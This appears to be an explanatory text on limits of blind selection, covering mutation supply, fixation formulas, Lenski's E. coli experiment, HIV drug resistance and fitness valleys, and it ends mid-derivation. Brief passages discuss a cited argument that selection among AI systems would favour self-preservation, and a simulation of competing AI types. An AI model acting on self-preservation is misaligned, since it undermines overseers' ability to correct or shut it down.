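# Population size, generation count and mutation supply as limits on blind selection

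## What blind selection needs before it can build anything

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common in a population. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in the nineteenth century to explain why organisms suit their environments, and population genetics later described mathematically how inherited variants spread and vanish. Selection is blind when no agent foresees or chooses the result. Blind selection produced eyes and wings, but it can spread a useful variant only after one has appeared. How soon that happens depends on how many copies the population makes, how often copying produces a useful error, and how many rounds of copying there are.

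### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970): members of a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

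Selection doesn't require genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would do as well. It doesn't require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. Even molecules outside cells can undergo selection. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. With a chemical that slowed copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, whereas both doubled in a minute without it.

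Philosophers have since found gaps in the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that fitness need not be heritable as long as the trait is. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in families, average height rises, even if height doesn't affect reproduction in the next generation. He also gave cases where all three conditions hold and nothing changes. If individuals of medium height reproduce most but their offspring scatter towards tall and short, selection and scatter can cancel exactly, leaving the population the same every generation. Because a trait can also spread by luck, he added that differences in the trait must help cause the differences in reproduction.

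Reproduction matters as much as elimination. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody breeds. The proportions shift, but he counts this culling as only a fragment of natural selection. It also cannot produce anything that was not in the starting population.

Even when repaired, the conditions concern only whether a population will change, not how fast or how far. A colony can meet them with ten cells or ten billion.

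A puzzle that Richard Dawkins made famous shows how much keeping partial progress reduces the number of tries needed. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, presents it as a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, which opens on one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels afresh every second needs about 26^23 tries, or about 10^25 years. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter needs at most about 23 × 26 = 598 tries, or about ten minutes.

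The lock is an easy case because every partial match counts as progress. Arthur compares evolution to a word game in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time and every step must be a real word. The route may be very long, or there may be none. In biology, each step must produce viable offspring instead of a real word. If correct letters change too often, the player loses them as fast as new ones are gained, and the search is no better than guessing.

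### A flask of bacteria

The terms of population genetics are easiest to learn from a real population. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve flasks of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the experiment is still going. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that each flask began from a single cell, so all its later genetic variation had to come from new mutations. Every day researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold, run out of sugar and stop growing until the next transfer.

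A *replicator* is anything whose copies resemble it and can leave copies of their own. Here each cell is a replicator. The copies need not be perfect. On Godfrey-Smith's account, parents and offspring need only be more alike than randomly chosen individuals of different generations. A *generation* is one round of copying, which for a bacterium means one division. Growing a hundredfold takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, divisions, and at that pace the populations have passed 75,000 generations. Generation length can differ between types. If one type splits in two every day and another every second day, the first multiplies by 2 a day and the second by only 1.41, so faster copying is an advantage in itself.

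The *population size* (N) is the number of individuals that could leave copies in a generation. In a flask, it grows from about 5 million cells just after a transfer to 500 million at the end of the day.

The *mutation rate* is the chance that a copy carries a new mutation. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, a study of other *E. coli* populations, which evolved in media containing lactose, uses a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴ per genome per generation, or about one new cell in 1,400. Any particular kind of mutation is much rarer. For example, one gene keeps the cell's lactose-digesting machinery switched off, and mutations that disable it occurred at a rate of 1.72 × 10⁻⁷. The *mutation supply* is the number of new mutants of a given kind, calculated by multiplying the mutation rate by the number of new cells. A day's growth adds about 495 million cells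 to one of Lenski's flasks, so these rates would produce roughly 350,000 new mutations of all kinds, but only about 85 that disable that gene.

Most of those mutants are lost. A mutation present in a single cell at the end of the day has a 99% chance of being left behind at the transfer, however useful it is. *Drift* is change in a variant's frequency through chance alone. Geneticists measure its strength with the *effective population size* (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would show the same random fluctuation as the real one. In Lenski's flasks, Ne is about 33 million, roughly the 5 million cells that survive each transfer multiplied by the 6.6 divisions that follow. Harsher dilution reduces Ne steeply. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* reports effective sizes between 42,500 and 92,800 for cultures diluted 100,000-fold every day.

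The *selection coefficient* (s) is a variant's proportional advantage in reproduction over its rivals. If a fraction p of the population carries the variant, then in one generation, leaving chance aside, that fraction grows by

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

The variant's share of the population grows slowly while it is rare, fastest when it is near half, and slowly again when few rivals remain. With s = 0.05 and a starting frequency of one cell in 33 million, the equation gives about 350 generations to reach half the population and another 95 or so to reach 99%. The whole rise takes a little over two months in the flask.

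The equation leaves out drift, which is most likely to eliminate a useful variant at the start, when few cells carry it. Once a lineage has grown to 500 cells by the end of the day, the chance that the next transfer misses all of them is below 1%, and a lineage with an advantage tends to grow from day to day. A useful variant has reached *establishment* when it is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it. *Fixation* is its spread to the whole population. Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009), in *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, identified one such case, the insertion of a single DNA letter that raised fitness by about 5% and spread through its flask between generations 500 and 1,500.

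### Blind and directed variation

Mutation is blind in the narrow sense that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help the organism. Biologists did not always accept this for bacteria. When a virus kills nearly every cell in a dish and a few resistant ones survive, an observer could easily suspect that the virus caused the resistance.

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested that suspicion. They grew many separate cultures from small numbers of cells, spread each one on a plate covered with virus, and counted the survivors. If contact with the virus caused resistance, the plates should have had similar counts. If resistance arose by chance during the earlier growth, cultures where it arose early would have many resistant cells, and most cultures would have few or none. The counts varied widely. Joshua and Esther Lederberg later pressed velvet onto a plate of colonies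 and stamped the same pattern onto several plates with virus. Resistant colonies grew in the same positions on each. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, interprets these experiments as separating a variant's origin, which is due to mutation, from its fate, which depends on selection.

Blind mutation still produces some changes much more often than others, and these biases themselves evolve. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, found that each of the twelve populations had developed its own rates for different kinds of genetic change. Such biases can make a useful trait more or less likely to arise, but they do not favour mutations for being useful.

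In directed variation, changes are biased toward those likely to help. Nature has a few examples. Some bacteria use a system called CRISPR to store snippets of an invading virus's DNA in their own genomes, and their descendants inherit immunity to that virus. A more familiar case is a human designer who changes a part because she expects the new one to work better. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, is also directed. It calculates which direction of change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would reduce the error, then adjusts them all at once, without having to select among random variants.

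Selection can still act on directed variants, as Godfrey-Smith allows, but it then explains less of the result. Population size and generation count are also less limiting, since a directed process may find in one step what blind mutation would need millions of copies to find. But variation has a direction only relative to some goal. A gradient computed from translation errors leads towards better translation, but neither towards nor away from a trait that has no effect on those errors. Such a trait could appear only as a side effect or by accident.

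### Favoured, reachable, reached in time

People who predict what evolution will produce often treat three questions as one: whether selection would favour the trait if it appeared, whether the available variation can produce it through intermediate forms that survive, and whether it can appear and spread in the time available. One episode in Lenski's E. coli experiment shows that the answers can differ greatly.

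The medium contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. The citrate helps the cells take up iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. A cell that could would have a large food supply to itself. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one flask began to use citrate weakly, and by generation 33,000 some of their descendants could use all of it. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability, even after 75,000 generations.

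Selection would probably have favoured the first step, slightly, from the first day of the experiment. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested this by engineering the step into older strains. The original mutation was a duplication that placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. In the ancestor of the whole experiment, the change seems to have raised fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest effect the test could detect. But evolution then made the same change harmful for a time in some lineages. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 strains from the years in between, by more than 20% in five of them.

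Where the route to citrate use was open, timing was still an obstacle. Early in the experiment, other mutations offered larger gains, and Leon and colleagues conclude that cells carrying them would have outcompeted a weak citrate-user before it could improve. The right mutations had to occur in a workable order, in a lineage that survived. Lenski notes that each population had tested billions of mutations, so they were not scarce in general.

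The three questions also call for different evidence. A head-to-head competition between two strains can settle the first. The second requires knowing what mutation can produce and how the intermediate forms fare. The third depends on population size, mutation rate and number of generations, which formulas for waiting times take into account. A model can answer one question and skip another. In a simulation in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), six types of AI begin in equal numbers and compete for 200 generations. This can show which type wins and how quickly, but the winner is present from the start, so the model gives no evidence on whether variation would have produced it.

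The distinction matters most for *convergent traits*, which would help almost any replicator persist or spread under nearly all conditions. Self-protection and the capture of resources are the standard examples. Their broad usefulness is a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't address the other two. Feeding on citrate is a clear case of resource capture, and citrate was in all twelve flasks every day, but only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it.

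Evolution repeats itself when useful changes arise easily. According to Lenski, more than half of the protein-altering mutations in the flasks that kept their normal mutation rate fell in 2% of the protein-coding genes. A trait's usefulness is therefore some guide to whether it will evolve when a single common mutation can produce it, but a much poorer guide when the trait requires several rare steps or passes through harmful ones.

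Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection among AI systems will favour traits such as self-preservation. Even if that is right, it leaves open whether training, the filtering of models before and after release, or copying from one model to another supplies enough variation, over enough generations, for such traits to appear and spread.

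## Mutation supply, and why viruses and bacteria adapt so fast

When one mutation is enough to produce a useful trait, two formulas estimate how long the trait takes to evolve. One gives the wait for a mutant whose descendants survive, and the other gives the time those descendants take to replace the rest of the population. Together they largely explain why HIV can become resistant to a drug within weeks, while a population of mammals might take thousands of years to acquire one particular change in its DNA.

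### The wait for one useful mutation

Suppose a population produces N offspring each generation, and each has a probability U of gaining a given useful mutation through a copying error. The mutation supply is then NU new mutants per generation, on average. If N is one million and U is one in 100 million, a new mutant appears about once every 100 generations.

Drift soon eliminates most of these mutants. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of loss in the first generation at about 37% when the advantage is small.

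R. A. Fisher worked out a way to calculate the overall chance of survival in 1922, as *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* recounts, and J. B. S. Haldane gave the usual answer in 1927. While carriers are rare they hardly compete with one another, so each one's line of descent has its own independent fate. In the simplest model, a carrier leaves a random number of offspring that averages 1 + s and follows a Poisson distribution. Let p be the probability that a carrier's line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring die out, which means that

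1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

For small s, approximating the exponential by the first three terms of its series gives p ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 5% advantage therefore has about a 10% chance of establishment (the exact equation gives 9.4%).

The rule fails for large advantages, since a probability cannot exceed 1. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports 200,000 simulations for each value of s, each starting with one mutant in a population of 250,000. The success rate was close to 2s for small s but fell below it as s increased. According to *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants*, nobody tried a test on living organisms until some eighty years after Haldane, and the few experiments since, on fungi, bacteria and nematode worms, confirm that chance plays a large part.

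A useful mutation is less likely to become established when reproduction is uneven. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general rule for the chance of establishment, 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. This variance is about 1 in the simplest model, but much larger if a few individuals produce most of the next generation.

Multiplying the supply by the chance of establishment gives 2NUs successful mutants per generation, so the average wait is

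T(wait) ≈ 1/(2NUs) generations.

The waiting time varies widely around that average. Half of populations succeed within 0.69 times the average, and 5% have still not succeeded after three times the average.

The mutation must then spread. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s, so going from one carrier in N to one non-carrier in N takes about (2/s) ln N generations. Lineages that escape early loss tend to be those that grew unusually fast at the start, which shortens the time to roughly

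T(sweep) ≈ (2/s) ln(Ns) generations.

Population size affects the two stages very differently. Doubling N halves the wait but adds only about 1.4/s generations to the sweep.

Both formulas assume a population of constant size in which each individual has one copy of each gene, every carrier has the same small advantage, and one mutation finishes spreading before the next starts. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) describes this one-at-a-time spread as the traditional view. That assumption fails when useful mutations are common. The formulas also assume that no useful mutants are present at the start, although a change in the environment can suddenly make an existing mutation useful. When the effective population size (Ne) is smaller than the actual number of individuals (N), Ne replaces N. The extra individuals still produce mutants,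 but each mutant's chance of establishment falls in proportion to Ne/N.

### Advantages too small for selection

The 2s rule also fails for very small advantages, because it implies that a mutation with no effect can never spread. In fact a neutral mutation that starts in one of N individuals has a 1/N chance of taking over by luck. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses in its simulations, covers both cases:

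P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

When Ns is 10, a useful mutation is 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. When Ns is 1, it is 2.3 times as likely. When Ns is 0.1, it is only 10% more likely than a neutral one, and an equally harmful mutation is only 10% less likely, so the population accumulates useful and harmful mutations almost indiscriminately.

Selection needs about 1/s generations to shift a variant's frequency substantially, while drift alone carries a variant to extinction or fixation in roughly N generations. If 1/s is much larger than N, drift eliminates or fixes the variant before selection can have much effect. Geneticists therefore treat a variant as effectively neutral when its effect is smaller than about 1/Ne. *GTDrift*, a database of drift in animals and plants, follows this convention.

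*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists effective sizes of 100,000 for the house mouse and 400 million for *E. coli*. An advantage of one part in a million is thus invisible to selection in mice but well within its reach in *E. coli*. (Mice have two copies of each gene, which halves their threshold without changing the comparison.)

The same limit may help to explain why large populations tend to copy their DNA more accurately. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying, but in a small population the benefit of a slight improvement is too small for selection to act on. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates per base are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with huge effective populations than in vertebrates with much smaller ones. Drift cannot be the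 whole explanation, since the yeast study finds mutation rates well above this limit in every species it examines, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast. Because larger populations tend to have lower mutation rates, mutation supply rises less steeply than population size.

### A mammal, a flask and a virus

The examples below assume that one particular change to a single DNA base gives a 5% advantage. The mammal-like population has the mouse's effective size, a generation of one year and a mutation rate typical of mammals. The flask is one of Lenski's. The yeast study's rate for *E. coli*, 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ mutations per genome per generation, is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for a given change at a given base. The virus figures come from *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV* (Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley, 2013), which studied a change that makes HIV resistant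 to a widely used drug.

| | Mammal-like population | Flask of *E. coli* | HIV in one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective population size | 100,000 | 33 million | 150,000 |
| Chance of the change per copy | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| New mutants per generation | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 0.3 |
| Average wait, in generations | 33,000 | 4,300 | 33 |
| Sweep, in generations | 340 | 570 | 360 |
| Length of a generation | 1 year | 3.6 hours | 2.6 days |
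| Average wait, in time | 33,000 years | 1.8 years | 3 months |
| Sweep, in time | 340 years | 3 months | 2.5 years |

The sweeps take similar numbers of generations, but the waits for a mutation differ a thousandfold. HIV in one patient has an effective population size close to the mouse's, and its wait is short because it copies its genome inaccurately. The bacteria copy theirs far more accurately than either, but their wait is short because they have large populations and short generations.

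Setting the two formulas equal shows where waiting stops being the bottleneck. The wait is shorter than the sweep when

NU > 1/(4 ln(Ns)).

The advantage s now appears only inside the logarithm, where it makes little difference. For the populations in the table, the threshold is between 0.017 and 0.03, or about one useful mutant every 30 to 60 generations. HIV is well above the threshold, and the other two are below it. Above the threshold, further supply brings diminishing returns because useful mutants from different lineages start to compete.

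All this concerns one exact change at one base, but often many different mutations would produce the same trait. Mutations that disable the lactose switch in *E. coli*, for example, would arise nearly six times per generation in a flask. If they gave a 5% advantage, the average wait would be less than two generations, or about six hours. A mammal population with a thousand equally useful mutations available would wait 33 generations instead of 33,000. The number of mutations that would produce a trait therefore matters as much as population size.

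### How HIV makes so many mutants

HIV stores its genes as RNA. When a virus particle enters an immune cell, an enzyme called reverse transcriptase copies the RNA into DNA, often making errors that it does not correct. The infected cell then releases new particles.

An untreated HIV infection can go on for years without symptoms. In *HIV population dynamics in vivo*, Coffin (1995) argued from several recent findings that during this time the virus is infecting and killing cells in enormous numbers, while the body replaces them about as fast. On this account, the number of rounds of copying contributes even more to HIV's variation than its error rate does, and mutations that make the virus resistant to a drug will inevitably be present before the patient takes it.

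Perelson and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 dynamics in vivo*, estimated how fast HIV reproduces in the body. They gave five infected people a protease inhibitor, a drug that prevents new particles from becoming infectious, and fitted a model to the fall in the amount of virus in the blood. Before treatment, production and removal are in balance, so they could infer the rate of production from the speed of the fall. The average was 10.3 billion particles a day. A generation, from the release of one particle to the release of its offspring, took 2.6 days, or about 140 generations a year. The production figure is probably too low, because it rests on an estimated half-life of almost six hours for a free particle. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, put the half-life at about 45 minutes, and faster removal implies faster production.

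To estimate the supply of mutations, it is better to count newly infected cells than the ten billion particles, because most of the relevant errors happen when reverse transcriptase copies the genome of a particle that has entered a cell, and few particles get that far. Perelson and Ribeiro put the number of newly infected cells at 100 million a day. They give an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per base per generation and say that about two-thirds of the errors substitute one base for another. As each base can change into three others, a particular substitution has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per infected cell and should occur some 670 times a day on average. This is the basis for the common statement that every possible single-base change arises in a patient every day. Perelson and Ribeiro add that many double changes do too.

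Measurements in patients support the error rate. Zanini, Puller and colleagues (2017), in *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1*, sequenced virus from untreated patients over several years. At positions where changes have almost no effect on the virus, selection neither removes nor spreads them, so they should build up at the mutation rate. They built up steadily, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per base per day, which agrees well with experiments in cell cultures. This rate is an average, and some kinds of change were about five times as frequent as others.

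Immunopaedia's *What causes the high mutation rates of HIV-1 in the human body* summarises work by Cuevas and colleagues, who found a rate more than a hundred times higher, 4 × 10⁻³ mutations per base, in viral DNA inside blood cells. Human enzymes that attack the viral genome had caused 98% of these mutations. The rate in virus circulating in the blood was 44 times lower, apparently because most of the heavily mutated genomes could not produce new particles. The lower figures are more relevant to adaptation, because a mutation in a genome that cannot reproduce adds nothing to the useful supply.

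Mutation rates vary widely among viruses. A table of published estimates, *Viral mutation rates expressed as nucleotide substitutions per site per cell infection*, gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ as one of the figures for HIV and 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ for herpes simplex, a DNA virus.

### How large is HIV's effective population?

A patient has around 100 million infected cells, but estimates of HIV's effective population size have ranged from that figure down to about a thousand. The effective size determines whether resistance is nearly certain to arise or depends partly on luck.

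The low estimates are based on genetic diversity. Some mutations leave the virus's proteins unchanged, and if selection doesn't act on them, larger populations should hold more of them. According to Pennings and colleagues, an influential 1997 analysis by Leigh-Brown used this reasoning to estimate about 1,000. Others studied mutations under selection and got much larger estimates. Rouzine and Coffin, for instance, inferred at least 100,000 in 1999 from how often pairs of mutations occurred together.

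Pennings and colleagues found a way to count the origins of resistance. At one position in reverse transcriptase, the virus normally has the DNA letters AAA. Changing the last letter to either C or T produces the same altered protein, which resists the drug efavirenz. If both versions appear in a patient, resistance must have arisen at least twice. Geneticists call it a *soft sweep* when several lineages spread together and much of the population's diversity survives. In a *hard sweep*, the descendants of a single mutant take over and most of the diversity disappears. Soft sweeps are typical when a population produces more than one useful mutant per generation, and hard sweeps when it produces fewer.

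In an earlier drug trial, the virus in seventeen patients became resistant through this change. Diversity near the mutation typically fell by only 15% in the seven patients who had both versions, compared with 71% in the ten who had one. A mixture of hard and soft sweeps implies a supply of around one mutant per generation. The best-fitting value for this supply was 0.3 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.97), and dividing it by the mutation rate gave an effective population size of 150,000 (80,000 to 480,000).

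The same data help explain why estimates of population size based on diversity are so low. Each sweep removes neutral variation, which takes a long time to return. Six to eighteen months after resistance had spread, diversity at sites where mutations leave the protein unchanged was still 53% below its earlier level. Such diversity therefore reflects past sweeps and population crashes more than the number of viruses now available to adapt.

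The gap between 150,000 and 100 million is harder to explain. Pennings and colleagues suggest that many resistance mutations arise in viruses that already carry harmful mutations, and disappear along with them. Rouzine, Coffin and Weinberger (2014), in *Fifteen Years Later*, accept that this can happen but doubt that the effect is strong enough to explain the gap. A resistance mutation gives an advantage of nearly 100% when the drug is present, whereas the fittest viruses in an untreated patient are only about 10% fitter than average. They regard 150,000 as a lower bound, because the patients' other drugs may have confined the virus to a few poorly treated tissues and because the calculation assumes that the two versions of the mutation are equally likely. In monkeys infected with a related virus and given efavirenz alone, the data implied a replicating population of more than a million.

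Evidence from animals conflicts with both extreme estimates of the virus's effective population size. *A spatio-temporal assessment of simian/human immunodeficiency virus (SHIV) evolution* points out that if the effective size equalled the number of infected cells, resistance should arise on hundreds of genetic backgrounds at once, which the study did not observe. It did observe several useful mutations spreading together, which would have been extremely unlikely with an effective size below 1,000.

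For a strongly useful mutation, 100,000 is a reasonable minimum for the effective population size, and the true size could be ten times higher or more. This qualifies the claim about daily mutations. The efavirenz mutation should arise about 200 times per generation based on the head count, but based on the effective size, a mutant with a real prospect of founding a resistant population appears only about once every nine days.

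### Combination therapy

Treatment with a single drug shows the effect of this supply. Rouzine and colleagues note that resistance appeared within one or two weeks. *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection* (Wei et al., 1995) describes a patient in whom a mutant resistant to the drug nevirapine had completely replaced the original virus in the blood after 28 days.

Giving three drugs at once should make resistance far rarer if the virus needs a separate mutation to resist each one. The table below assumes 100 million infected cells and a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁶ for each required mutation. Its last column allows for mutants that accumulated before treatment. A harmful mutation settles at a frequency equal to its mutation rate divided by the fraction by which it reduces fitness. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012)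 uses a reduction of 5% for resistance mutations when no drug is present.

| Changes needed in one genome | How often they arise together in one copying | Infected cells that already carry them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 times a day | 13,000 |
| 2 | once in 7 months | 2 |
| 3 | once in 90,000 years | 0.0002 |

The last entry means about one patient in 4,000. This risk is much higher than the figure of 90,000 years suggests, because a virus can acquire its mutations one after another over the months or years before treatment. The estimate assumes that the mutations arise independently and that their harmful effects on the virus simply combine. If the effective size of 150,000 is the right multiplier, the chance is several hundred times smaller.

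*Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* provides some direct evidence of the difference between one change and two. It reports a search for resistant variants in patients before treatment. Certain variants one base away from the normal virus were present in four of five patients, at frequencies between 0.02% and 0.12%. Two important variants that require two changes did not appear, but neither did some other single-base variants, perhaps because they impaired the virus too much or were too rare for the method to detect.

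Treatment results agree with the broad prediction. *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics of HIV* reports that the chance of resistance evolving in a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s. But the details do not fit the idea that the virus must acquire all its mutations at once. Pennings cites a British study of 4,306 patients who began three-drug treatment between 1996 and 2003. After two years, 13% had resistant virus, but more than half of these had virus resistant to only one class of drug. Only 1% of all patients had virus resistant to three classes.

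One mutation is evidently sometimes enough to let the virus grow, even with two working drugs still in the body. Pennings therefore proposes that combination therapy works largely by shrinking the viral population, so that fewer mutants of any kind arise. It also slows the growth of the mutants that do arise. In her fitted model, a resistant virus leaves 1.54 offspring on average under nevirapine alone, but only 1.017 under triple therapy. In Haldane's model, those values give a single mutant about a 60% chance of establishment under nevirapine alone and 3% under triple therapy. Uneven drug levels may also matter, since Perelson and Ribeiro note that drugs may not reach all tissues equally. A virus in a tissue that only one drug reaches needs to resist only that drug.

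These explanations all fit the same formula. Requiring more mutations lowers U, suppressing the virus lowers N, and the remaining drugs reduce a mutant's ability to grow. The treatment record shows that cutting the supply of successful mutants slows evolution, but it is hard to tell from that record which of the three contributed most.

If better treatments make useful mutants rarer, the resistance that still evolves should more often descend from a single mutant, leaving the viral population less diverse. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, tested this in HIV from 6,717 patients treated between 1989 and 2013. The treatments ranged from AZT alone, which kept the virus suppressed for a year in 5% of patients, to a combination that did so in 100%. Each resistance mutation was associated with a marked loss of diversity under the better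 treatments but not under the worse ones. A 2017 correction to 140 of the sequences did not change the conclusions. However, each patient's virus was sampled at only one point in time, and in a later paper on time series the group treats a change in mutation supply as one of two possible explanations for the pattern.

### Bacteria and borrowed genes

Bacteria reach a high mutation supply with much more accurate copying. In rich broth at body temperature, *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so a single cell can have a billion descendants in ten hours, about as many as a millilitre of broth will support. At the rate in the yeast study's table, those cells would carry some 800,000 new mutations in total. Roughly 14 million single-base changes are possible in the genome, and any particular change would be present in about one such culture in 14. In a litre, each would arise about 70 times.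 The human gut contains tens of trillions of bacteria, though these belong to many species and mostly divide far more slowly than cells in broth.

Bacteria can also acquire genes from other bacteria, including distantly related species, and pass them on to their offspring. The formula leaves out this source of variation. Some bacteria build a bridge to a neighbouring cell and send it a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that copies itself separately from the main chromosome. Others take up loose DNA from dead cells, or receive bacterial DNA from viruses that accidentally packed it in place of their own.

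For gene transfer, the rate of transfer replaces U in the waiting time. Suppose that one cell in a billion acquires a certain plasmid each generation. A flask with an effective size of 33 million would then receive it about once in 30 generations. Many mutations occur at a similar rate, but the plasmid can deliver a complete gene, hundreds of bases long, for an enzyme that destroys penicillin, which point mutations would have to assemble step by step. Transfer is still blind, but the genes in circulation have mostly been through selection in some other cell, so they are much more likely to work than a random stretch of DNA.

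Transfer can also undermine combination therapy, which relies on resistance to each drug arising independently. In Japan in the 1950s, doctors found dysentery bacteria that resisted four kinds of drug. Researchers there then showed that the bacteria could pass all four resistances to *E. coli* in a single step, because the genes travelled together on a plasmid. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis rarely if ever acquires resistance this way. Its resistance comes from mutations in its own chromosome, and combinations of drugs have remained the standard treatment since resistance to the first drug, streptomycin, appeared in the 1940s.

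### What transmission throws away

Variation produced inside one patient affects the wider epidemic only if it reaches someone else. A *transmission bottleneck* is the small number of particles that start a new infection. Perelson and Ribeiro report that about 80% of sexually transmitted HIV infections descend from a single virus, so nearly all the diversity that built up in one person is usually lost in transmission.

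SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, has a similar bottleneck and much less time in each host. Comparisons of virus from people in the same household usually suggest that one or a few particles started the infection in the second person. Yet an infected person may carry billions of particles at the peak, and with about one error per million bases copied, every possible change to a single base probably arises many times.

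A mutant might make up one in a million of the particles early in an infection and grow 50% faster per round of copying than its rivals. If a round takes ten hours and the patient infects someone after five days, the mutant has 12 rounds to grow. It becomes about 130 times more common but still makes up only one particle in 7,700. If a single particle founds the next infection, that is also the chance that it is the mutant. With five founding particles, the chance that at least one is the mutant is about one in 1,500.

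A mutant that gets through can still die out, because many people with COVID-19 infect nobody and a few infect a great many. By the general version of Haldane's rule, a variant with a slight advantage in spreading between people is a tenth as likely to establish itself if the variance in onward infections is 10 instead of 1.

SARS-CoV-2 still evolved quickly because so many people caught it. A million infections give the hypothetical mutant about 130 chances to found a new infection. Long infections also get around the bottleneck. In some people with weakened immune systems, the virus persists for months, long enough for useful mutations to spread through the whole viral population and for others to arise on top of them. Even a single particle that founds an infection in another person can then carry all of these mutations. Many virologists suspect that heavily mutated variants such as Alpha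 and Omicron began this way.

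## Waiting for several mutations and crossing fitness valleys

Some traits help only when several changes are present together. A signalling protein and the receptor that responds to it, for example, are each useless without the other, so whichever change comes first brings no benefit and may do harm. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape, with each mutation as a step. A *fitness valley* is a set of intermediate forms less fit than both the starting form and the final one. If the intermediates are exactly as fit as the starting form, they form a plateau instead.

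Selection does not help a population into a valley, but a carrier of the first mutation can still leave descendants, and each descendant is another chance for the second mutation to occur. The two mutations therefore do not have to occur in the same act of copying. If each has a probability of one in a billion, crossing the valley usually takes far fewer than the 10¹⁸ copies needed, on average, for both to occur at once.

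### Two mutations, step by step

Suppose an asexual population has N members. The first mutation occurs with probability u₁ per copy, and the second occurs with probability u₂ when a carrier of the first is copied. The double mutant is useful and becomes established with probability p. To begin with, let the first mutation be neutral.

In a small population, about Nu₁ carriers of the first mutation arise per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over by drift. The population size cancels, so the first mutation fixes at a rate of about u₁ whatever the value of N. Every member then carries it, and successful double mutants arise at a rate of Nu₂p. The total wait is

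T ≈ 1/u₁ + 1/(Nu₂p) generations,

and the first term is usually much the larger.

In a large population, the second mutation tends to arise while carriers of the first are still rare, and the double mutant takes over without the first mutation ever having fixed by itself. Geneticists call this *stochastic tunneling*. Its rate depends on q, the chance that the lineage of a single carrier produces a successful double mutant before it dies out. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, find q by considering what happens first to that carrier. It may die, divide in two, or produce a successful double mutant. If it divides, the chance that at least one of the two resulting lineages succeeds is 2q − q². Averaging over the three outcomes gives, for rare mutations,

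q² + dq = u₂p,

where d is the fitness cost of the first mutation. If d is zero, q = √(u₂p). If d is large compared with √(u₂p), the q² term is negligible and q ≈ u₂p/d. Since carriers arise at a rate of Nu₁, the average waits are

T ≈ 1/(Nu₁√(u₂p)) for a neutral intermediate, and

T ≈ d/(Nu₁u₂p) for a costly one.

The square root comes from the way neutral lineages grow. Most die out within a few generations, but about one in T survives for T generations. By then it has grown to about T members, so it has made about T × T copies in all. Producing one successful double mutant takes about 1/(u₂p) copies, which a lineage makes if it lasts for 1/√(u₂p) generations. If u₂ is one in a billion and p is 0.2, that means five billion copies, which takes a lineage 70,000 generations. About one lineage in 70,000 lasts that long, and these rare lineages account for nearly all the successes.

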